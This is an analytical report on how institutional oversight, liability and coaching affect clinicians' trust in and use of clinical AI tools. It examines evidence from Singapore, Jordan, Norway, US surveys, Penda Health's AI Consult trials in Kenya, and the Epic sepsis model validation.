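A public clinic in Singapore used several of these methods at once. In January 2025 it began running every chest X-ray through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program that marks suspected abnormalities with a heatmap. Doctors there had normally waited about an hour for a radiologist's report. Under the new arrangement, if the AI classed an X-ray as normal, a doctor could look at it and send the patient home, and a radiologist would report on it by the next day. If the AI classed it as abnormal, a radiologist would report on it early, the same day. Doctors could depart from either route. A radiologist still read every X-ray, and the clinic could call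 a patient back.

The organisation had tested the program locally and lowered its threshold for calling a film abnormal from 0.15 to 0.10, so that it would miss fewer abnormal films. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* reports 93.2% sensitivity and 71.7% specificity at the new threshold. In that test, 76.7% of the films flagged as abnormal really were, and 91.3% of those called normal really were.

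In ten weeks of routine use, the AI flagged 410 of 587 films (70%), more than its test results would predict. The published figures imply that about half of the test films were abnormal, and with that mix the AI should flag about 61%. At the same accuracy, it would flag 70% only if about 64% of the clinic's films were abnormal, which seems high for primary care. The AI may instead have raised more false alarms in use than in testing. The study does not report how many of the 410 flags the radiologists confirmed, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

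The researchers interviewed 20 of the 31 doctors who had used the program, ten individually and ten in two groups. Some said the institution's support made the program acceptable. One found it more credible "when the whole institution has put weight behind it" and expected extra safeguards as a result. Many assumed that somebody had tested the AI rigorously. There had been a local test, but their confidence seems to have come from the institution's reputation as much as from the results. Others wanted to see the numbers. One doctor felt reassured about normal results after a briefing on the AI's sensitivity.

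Not everyone welcomed the endorsement. One doctor complained that staff tend to follow orders from above without asking why, and wanted a say before the program launched. Another thought the program was unnecessary because a wait of an hour and a half was not bad.

Colleagues also influenced doctors' trust in the AI and their use of it. Doctors shared stories of its successes, such as when it spotted a collapsed lung, which led to prompt treatment. One said she would probably use the AI less if many others avoided it. Another pointed out that a popular tool can still be wrong, and that she would be the one calling the patient back.

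The doctors trusted the AI's normal results more than its abnormal ones. Many were happy to use a normal result to send a patient home sooner, but some preferred to wait for the radiologist after an abnormal result because the AI tended to "overcall". Doctors whose trust matches the tool's accuracy should respond in roughly this way to a lower threshold for flagging abnormalities, which misses fewer of them but causes more false alarms.

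The radiologists' continued involvement had the clearest effect on what doctors would accept. The doctors felt protected because a specialist would check every film, and they valued sharing the legal responsibility. One said that without radiologists the family doctor would carry all the blame, which would be "quite unfair". Another thought that using a program still on trial would be no defence in court, although using a widely accepted one might be.

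These interviews are good evidence of what reassured the doctors, but not of how much each reassurance changed their behaviour. Every doctor had the endorsement, the briefings and the radiologists, so there was no comparison group. The researchers do not report how often doctors acted on the AI's answer before the radiologist's report. The doctors may also have softened their criticism, because a fellow physician interviewed them at work and the investigator who had overseen the program's introduction sat in on the first two sessions.

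### Trust in the institution behind the tool

Jordanian clinicians described something similar, although many were imagining AI they had not yet used. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* draws on interviews with 22 clinicians at eight institutions, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. A senior cancer nurse would trust a tool if the people responsible for the hospital trusted it, explaining, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." Relying on those people to vouch for a tool is reasonable, provided that they have evaluated it.

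Other clinicians had medical reasons for wanting evidence that an AI tool worked locally. An infectious disease specialist noted that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics from those in the United States, so an AI trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. Testing the tool on the hospital's own patients might address that objection, but a general endorsement from the hospital would not.

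Inexperienced clinicians may need less persuading to trust AI than senior ones. A second-year emergency doctor compared AI to a "silent supervisor" and found the idea comforting. Seventeen of the 22 participants worried that AI might sound confident when it was wrong, and several thought junior staff would find such an error hardest to challenge.

In Norway, trust depends heavily on the kind of organisation involved. Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026), in *Is accuracy enough?*, surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients of clinical neurophysiology departments, which test how well nerves, muscles and the brain work. They asked which organisations respondents trusted to store and use their health data securely, lawfully and ethically for training AI.

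| Trusted with health data for training AI | Staff | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Public healthcare providers | 78% | 86% |
| Universities and research institutes | 71% | 72% |
| Private healthcare providers | 31% | 23% |
| Industry or commercial suppliers | 8% | 11% |

The gap between public providers and companies is large, but the question was about handling data. Someone could distrust a company with their medical records and still believe that its software reads nerve tests accurately. Other answers are closer to trust in the tool. Among staff, 61% said they would trust an AI system more if its developers had trained it on Norwegian data, and 52% if they had developed it in Norway. The sample was small, and Dunker and colleagues could not calculate a response rate for staff because department leaders forwarded the invitation.

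American physicians say they care more about evidence than endorsement when adopting AI. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% said that validation of a tool's safety and efficacy by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, was important in helping them adopt it. Fewer said the same of a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty (48%) or other physicians' use of the tool (44%).

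This seems to conflict with the interviews in Singapore and Jordan. Part of the explanation may be that physicians who want validation by a "trusted entity" are relying on that entity's word as well as on the evidence, since few would read the validation report. People may also underestimate how much leaders and colleagues influence them. The same survey suggests that an institution's involvement does reassure physicians about privacy. For AI tools their institution provided, 42% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy, compared with 71% for other tools. This difference may well be justified, because hospitals can negotiate contracts about patient data.

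### Complaints that get an answer

In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 88% of physicians also called a designated channel for feedback about problems important. The 2026 report again lists such a channel among the top requirements but gives no percentage, so it does not show whether demand has changed. Neither survey covered whether physicians had such a channel or whether anyone replied to their feedback.

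Replying to clinicians' feedback probably matters more for trust than collecting it. A form that nobody reads could even reduce trust, because staff would learn that the hospital had been told about a fault and had not fixed it. TechTarget's *How health systems are building clinician trust in AI* describes a better arrangement at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. If a clinician does not understand why a suggestion appeared, the informatics team explains it, then tries to make the system more accurate or at least clearer. Duke Health in North Carolina tries tools on progressively larger groups of clinicians and collects their concerns at each stage.

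These practices are sensible, but the accounts come from the leaders who run them, and TechTarget gives no figures for trust before and after they were introduced. The lack of a known reporting route at the Brisbane hospital may have added to radiologists' frustration, but the software's false alarms alone could explain it.

### Who takes the blame?

Liability is one of clinicians' main worries. When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by their likely effect on trust and adoption, a clear liability framework had the best average rank, and 31% put it first. In the Norwegian survey, 70% of staff were concerned about responsibility when something goes wrong. A senior Jordanian cardiologist said that a doctor who overrides correct advice will have to explain why, while one who follows wrong advice is still the professional in charge.

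Real malpractice cases offer little guidance so far, because most settle out of court or take years. Researchers have therefore given invented cases to mock jurors. In one series, a radiologist misses bleeding in the brain on a CT scan and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that radiologists may face an "AI penalty" if AI software catches an abnormality they miss. When the software also missed the bleed, about half the participants sided with the patient.

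That share fell to a third when the researchers told jurors the software's false omission rate, which is the share of its "clear" results that are wrong. Jurors may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable program must have been hard to see. According to AJMC (2026), they were also less likely to side with the patient when they knew the false discovery rate, which is the share of the software's flags that are wrong. At Hospital B this rate is 73%, and a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag could cite that figure in their defence, but only if the hospital had measured it.

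A hospital's choice of workflow also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (*Nature Health*, March 2026) reports an experiment in which the same research group randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to read one of two versions of the case. In both versions, the AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after.

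Reading first without the AI may also reduce automation bias, as the dermatology experiment suggested. But more than half of the jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, argued that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because they face serious consequences if they disagree with it and are wrong. If Baird is right, patients will have more unnecessary scans and follow-up, but the experiment measured jurors' opinions, not what radiologists do.

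Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, this time on treatment, reported in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They used an invented case in which a woman with ovarian cancer got worse after chemotherapy. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. American adults (who might serve on a jury), German adults, and German physicians (who can act as court-appointed experts) rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

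| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a doctor looks more reasonable for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it, while accepting or rejecting unusual advice makes little difference. But a doctor who rejects standard advice in this story also gives an unusual dose, so that comparison mixes two reasons for disapproval. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose is more informative. Americans rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave. In Germany, the AI's agreement made almost no difference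 to how the public rated the unusual dose, but it raised physicians' ratings of that dose by 0.76 points.

These results suggest that agreeing with the hospital's AI offers modest legal protection, since even the least popular decision scored above the middle of the scale on average. The researchers excluded more than 40% of participants, mostly under preset rules for incomplete surveys and failed attention checks. They collected the data in 2023 and 2024, and jurors who have since become used to AI may judge differently.

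Hospitals seldom seem to tell clinicians who is responsible for what when they use AI. In a 2026 survey described in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, only 22% of clinicians who knew of AI policies at work said these set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. A hospital's policy can't bind a court, but the hospital can use it to state whether it will support a doctor who overrides a tool and records a good reason. Contracts with vendors can also affect who is liable. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-jury research, told AJMC that software companies will probably be in a better position to shield themselves from liability, which could leave more of it with hospitals and doctors.

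### Could oversight make trust worse?

An endorsement is useful only if poor tools are less likely than good ones to get it. Suppose half of the tools on the market are good. One hospital tests each tool properly and approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, so 82% of its approved tools are good. Another hospital relies on brochures and approves 90% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones, so only 53% of its approved tools are good. Staff who are told only that a tool is approved may trust it equally at both hospitals.

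The danger is realistic because many American hospitals do not report testing most of their predictive models on local data, and clinicians there may assume the models have been tested. Some clinicians interviewed in Singapore and Jordan do rely on such assumptions. No experiment discussed here has given clinicians a poor tool with and without a hospital's endorsement, so the size of the effect is unknown. Endorsing a bad tool may also do lasting damage to clinicians' trust in AI. Some of the Norwegian staff wrote that earlier experience with poor AI had made them trust such systems less in general.

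Clinicians could become less careful if they know someone will check their work later. Suppose an AI wrongly calls 100 abnormal films normal. A doctor who reads each one attentively catches 60 before the patients leave. The radiologist finds 36 of the remaining 40 the next day and misses four. If the doctor relaxes and catches only 20, the radiologist finds 72 and misses eight. The patients are still much safer than without a radiologist, but 80 of them go home with a problem that nobody has spotted yet, instead of 40.

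Some of the Singapore doctors said they were comfortable trusting the AI as a first triage because a radiologist would read the films again. They may have read the films less attentively, or they may have read them with the usual care and only acted sooner. The researchers did not measure attention or missed abnormalities. The radiologists might also be less careful if they assume the doctor and the AI have already looked.

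### When staff use tools nobody approved

Oversight could also drive clinicians away from approved tools if it takes too long. Researchers call the use of AI without the organisation's permission "shadow AI". In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) found it in written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI at work. The questions were about AI in general, but physicians volunteered that they used ChatGPT, mostly through personal accounts and on their own devices.

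Some physicians asked ChatGPT for possible diagnoses in rare or puzzling cases. One had entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, after removing identifying details. Another used it to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Several had programmed their own tools. Petersson and colleagues think physicians turned to these tools because they lacked approved alternatives and their institutions were slow. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask how long approval took, and some physicians said they were just curious. The survey also closed in January 2024, when ChatGPT was little more than a year old and few hospitals could have approved an alternative.

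Wolters Kluwer, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI products for healthcare, commissioned a more recent survey of 518 American health workers in December 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17% of respondents and 15% of doctors admitted using an unapproved tool, and that one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care. The true figures may be higher, since respondents had to admit to breaking the rules.

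In Wolters Kluwer (2026), 45% of respondents who had used unapproved tools mainly wanted a faster workflow, and 24% mainly wanted better functionality than the approved tools offered. These percentages describe fewer than 90 people, but they suggest that approving a tool quickly won't be enough if staff find it worse than the chatbot on their phones.

Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, argue that hospitals need to be both quick and open. They expect workarounds to continue in a hospital that is open but slow, despite everyone's good intentions, and a backlash if a hospital is quick but does not explain itself. Their example is a data platform in England's National Health Service, which NHS England credits with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres. About 60,000 patients withdrew their records from such uses in roughly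 four months of 2026, and a minister linked the withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir, the company involved. The example concerns patients' trust in a data system, so it is only an analogy for clinicians' trust in decision support.

Clinicians may also use more AI regardless of what their employers do. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* cites two surveys of British general practitioners in which the share using generative AI rose from about one in five to one in four by 2025. In the later survey, 95% of users had received no professional training in it. If doctors ignored a ban, the hospital would have no record of the AI advice they were getting.

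### Has anyone compared more oversight with less?

*Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a survey of 1,136 American nurses, comes closest to answering this question. It covered AI policies, training, support from supervisors and nurses' use of generative AI. In the past year, 65.3% of the nurses had used generative AI for a work task. Training and support at work were both associated with whether nurses used AI and how often they used it clinically.

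This does not show that training or support changed anything, because nurses who already use AI have more reason to attend a course or discuss it with a supervisor. Among untrained nurses, interest in training was associated with use, which suggests that enthusiasm explains part of the pattern. The nurses came from a commercial online panel that may over-represent people comfortable with technology, and each answered only once. It is also unclear whether more use is a good result, because the survey did not establish whether the AI's answers were right or whether nurses relied on them appropriately.

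No study cited here compared clinicians' trust in the same tool at hospitals with stronger and weaker oversight. Settling responsibility has the best experimental support of the five mechanisms, but participants in those experiments judged a doctor rather than using a tool. The nearest test of supplying evidence is the trial of nudges, which could not separate the effect of the reminder of the model's accuracy from that of the coloured light. Support for vouching and safety nets comes mainly from interviews. The only evidence on answering complaints comes from surveys of what physicians want and hospital leaders' descriptions of what they do. A hospital could start to fill that gap by recording how often clinicians follow a tool's advice before they report a fault and after they receive a reply.

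## What happened when one clinic network managed its clinicians' use of AI?

Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, logged how often its clinicians acted on an AI tool's advice. When it found that they often ignored the advice, it coached them to take more notice. Researchers also followed what happened to the patients.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor in the room. In 2019 and 2020 the network added simple reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. It also made other efforts to improve quality, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the reminders covered few conditions, and Penda turned to a language model for the rest.

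### A button clinicians had to press

Penda introduced the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinical officers could click a button in the patient's record and choose the kind of advice they wanted. The software then sent the visit details, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and displayed the reply.

Clinicians used AI Consult in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. Clinicians credited training and help from colleagues with winning their trust. This support may explain the rise, but there were no untrained clinics for comparison. After complaints about long replies, Penda also added a one-paragraph summary, which clinicians chose for 61% of their requests.

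Other accounts give different figures for use. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report use in about 60% of visits. Park (2025), in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*, reports that Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, estimated it at about half.

The definition of a visit probably explains most of the difference. The 47% is a share of all visits, including those for laboratory tests, dental care and the pharmacy, where staff hardly ever used the tool. A separate study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), counted only clinical consultations, about 26,100 a month from July to September 2024. Penda averaged about 32,300 visits of all kinds a month that year. If September was a typical month, 47% of all visits would be about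 15,200, or 58% of consultations. The 60% may also describe a later month, since Penda did not replace the first version until January 2025.

Use varied widely between clinics. By September, clinicians at Kangemi used the tool in 81% of consultations, compared with 41% at Umoja 2. Korom told Park that clinicians did not always have time to read the advice and often felt they didn't need it. The second reason is a problem for any tool that gives advice only on request, because clinicians who are confident but wrong see no reason to ask.

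### Popular advice that changed little

Clinicians seemed to like the advice. They rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs up. But they did not always use it. For the safety study, Penda recruited 30 doctors to review 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had asked for the longest form of advice. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in the record in response to the advice. In a quarter, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the software had offered helpful guidance.

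The reviewers judged 115 replies (7.8%) to contain potentially harmful recommendations, including 37 that raised major concerns. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. Penda's earlier internal audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe replies. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as unsafe. A hospital that relied only on this kind of internal audit could be too confident in its tool.

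Agweyu and colleagues also conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in the final record in 67 of 115 cases (58%), whereas the advice removed or reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 records that contained a risk (22%). The comparison is unfair to the clinicians. In many of the most serious cases, the software had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so the mistake would have stayed in the record even if the clinician had ignored the advice, but helpful advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed something.

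### Alerts that appeared without a request

The second version, launched in January 2025, checked every visit automatically. When a clinician finished filling in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sent the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick meant it had found no problem. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert appeared in a pop-up window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still reject the advice.

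Penda's staff tested many details before launch. They first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In another early design, closing one red alert triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Staff added the green tick because, in testing without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

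From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 of its clinics. The tool ran in shadow mode for the other half, recording the alerts they would have seen.

Penda's managers summarised the results as the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last check of at least one part of the record was red. For example, if a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, gets a red alert and closes it without changing the prescription, the visit is left in red. If the clinician removes the antibiotic instead, the software checks again and will probably show green. Shadow mode made it possible to calculate the same rate for clinicians who never saw an alert.

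The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups. In the first month it was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool, so the alerts were changing very few decisions.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that too many simultaneous requests had badly slowed the system, so its advice came too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine. Others saw the alerts and dismissed them, which OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes to clinicians not knowing how important red alerts were.

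The delay may have contributed to one patient's death. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet appear reliably and the system did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. In the comparison group, where the alerts were hidden from clinicians, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the software also raised red alerts. Penda's reviewers thought that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

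### Coaching, champions and rankings

In March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Each clinic had a peer champion, a clinician who used the tool well and coached colleagues weekly. In training sessions, clinicians reviewed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, so that the tool's advice would arrive in time.

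Clinicians also received their own "left in red" rate and their decile rank among colleagues. Many were surprised by how they compared. Managers praised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates reached zero, but among those with the highest rates, the rate fell at first and then rose again towards the end.

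Clinicians with the tool also set off fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. By the end, at least half of the 20-point gap in the "left in red" rate was already present at the first check.

Korom and colleagues see this as evidence of learning, and it may be. The fall also appeared in alerts about treatment alone, so it probably reflected more than clinicians filling in missing details. But clinicians could also have learned to write notes in ways that avoided alerts. Their notes were already longer than the comparison group's, and the gap widened after the coaching began.

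### Did clinicians make fewer errors?

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the records without knowing about AI Consult or which group each clinician was in. In the weeks after coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

| Fewer errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
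|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that the reviewers found serious treatment errors in about 57% of the comparison group's visits and, even with coaching, in about 49% of visits with AI Consult. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so neither percentage is a precise measure of bad care.

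Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their paper add up to only 39,579. The difference seems to come from swapped digits in the size of the group with AI Consult, which is 20,589 in the paper and 20,859 in OpenAI's article. The mistake is too small to affect the results.

A more serious concern is that OpenAI, which sells the model behind AI Consult, paid for the research, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Keeping the reviewers unaware of the groups protects against some bias, but not against biased choices about what to measure or emphasise.

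The reviewers also judged written records, not the visits themselves. A clinician who examined a child properly but wrote little could be rated worse than one who did the same examination and described it fully. When the researchers had two OpenAI models rate the records, those ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, larger than the physicians' ratings showed. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy a language model.

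Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Among them, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. They were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment after an inappropriate prescription (8%) than after an appropriate one (12%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

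### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the rollout ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues report that the company had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

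The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

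This is probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group could have more failures even if the tool helps. An invented example with two clinics shows how.

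| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 800 (4.0%) | 10 of 200 (5.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics together | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) |

Patients can do better with AI at each clinic but worse with AI overall if most of the AI patients attend clinics where treatment fails more often. In the trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, though each was very uncertain. Differences between clinicians may also have affected the overall result, because one busy clinician with many failures can raise a group's raw total but has less influence once the analysis allows for those differences.

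The adjusted estimate is the fairer comparison, but it is still inconclusive. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the article does not make clear that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

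### Better notes, similar outcomes

The trial found better records with AI Consult, but no clear benefit to patients. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with AI Consult.

The trial may have been too small. Its designers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, a larger reduction than most tools could be expected to achieve. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

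Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, also points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does. Some benefits may take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

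The records may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers were partly rating the model's own writing. The trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were also similar. These comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a real benefit. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

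Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

| What clinicians did after a red alert | Share of 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed part of it | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed it at least in part. The panel evidently often considered partial compliance inadequate. But the reviewers were working from records, without a patient waiting, and safe advice is not always worth acting on. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they were seldom wrong.

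### How much did the coaching achieve?

The rollout is the best evidence in this case that an organisation can change how clinicians use AI. A change in the patients or the season would also have affected the comparison group, so it is unlikely to explain the fall in the "left in red" rate. OpenAI calls the coaching "strikingly effective".

However, Penda randomly assigned the tool but not the coaching. Every clinician with AI Consult was in the coaching programme. In the month before it began, engineers had cut the average response time to under three seconds and rewritten the instructions that had caused needless alerts, and clinicians had had time to get used to the tool. Any of these changes could have lowered the rate without the coaching.

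The evidence that the tool prevented more errors after coaching began is also weaker than it looks. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that, if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about 7% of the time for treatment errors and about 18% of the time for diagnostic errors. Only the improvement in history-taking, itself a borderline result, is hard to attribute to chance.

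The later trial does not provide the missing comparison with uncoached use of the tool, because some of its clinicians had presumably been coached weeks earlier and Penda's usual audits and feedback continued. Its researchers added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts reviewed. But the trial's unclear effect on patients cannot confidently be attributed to a lack of coaching, since the coached rollout had not shown a clear benefit to patients either.

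The left in red rate is also a flawed target because, like any rate of agreement, it does not measure whether clinicians were right. The colours were informative, as reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, compared with 34% where it was green. But about a third of the red visits had no treatment error, and about a third of the green ones had an error that the software had not caught.

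Rejecting a red alert lowers a clinician's score and following it raises the score, even when the alert is wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Prescribing tablets would have been the easiest way to improve that clinician's ranking. Penda had checked its red alerts and found them generally good before it began the coaching, so the pressure to follow them probably did more good than harm. A fairer score would give credit for justified overrides, but a doctor would have to review a sample of alerts to identify them.

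## Do patients become safer when AI tools enter routine care?

Penda Health's trial found better records but no clear benefit to patients, and most AI tools in hospitals have never had a trial of that kind. Researchers have studied sepsis alerts more than most of these tools. Hospitals have used the alerts for years, and sepsis kills often enough for studies to use deaths as an outcome. Earlier treatment improves a patient's chances, so a timely warning could plausibly save lives.

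### The first Epic model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

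| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It gave no alert in 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Only 843 of the 6,971 stays it flagged involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

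A hospital that knows the sensitivity, the specificity and its own sepsis rate can work out the 12% without the table:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

About 66 of every 1,000 stays at Michigan involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of those (33%) and wrongly flagged 159 of the other 934 (17%), so 22 of its 181 alerts (12%) were correct. Even if it had flagged all 66 sepsis cases, with the same number of false alarms, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct, because so few patients had sepsis.

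Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged hospital stays to find one such patient.

Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that the company's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals therefore need to know what a vendor counted as a case when they read its performance figures.

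The model's scores may also have reflected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score and then receive a sepsis warning. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites an evaluation in which the model's success rate was 87% overall but 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures appear to measure how well the model ranked patients by risk, in which case 50% would be no better than chance.

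Other hospitals got very different results. Researchers usually measure how well a model ranks patients, called discrimination, as the chance that it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. This was 0.63 at Michigan, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across validations. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

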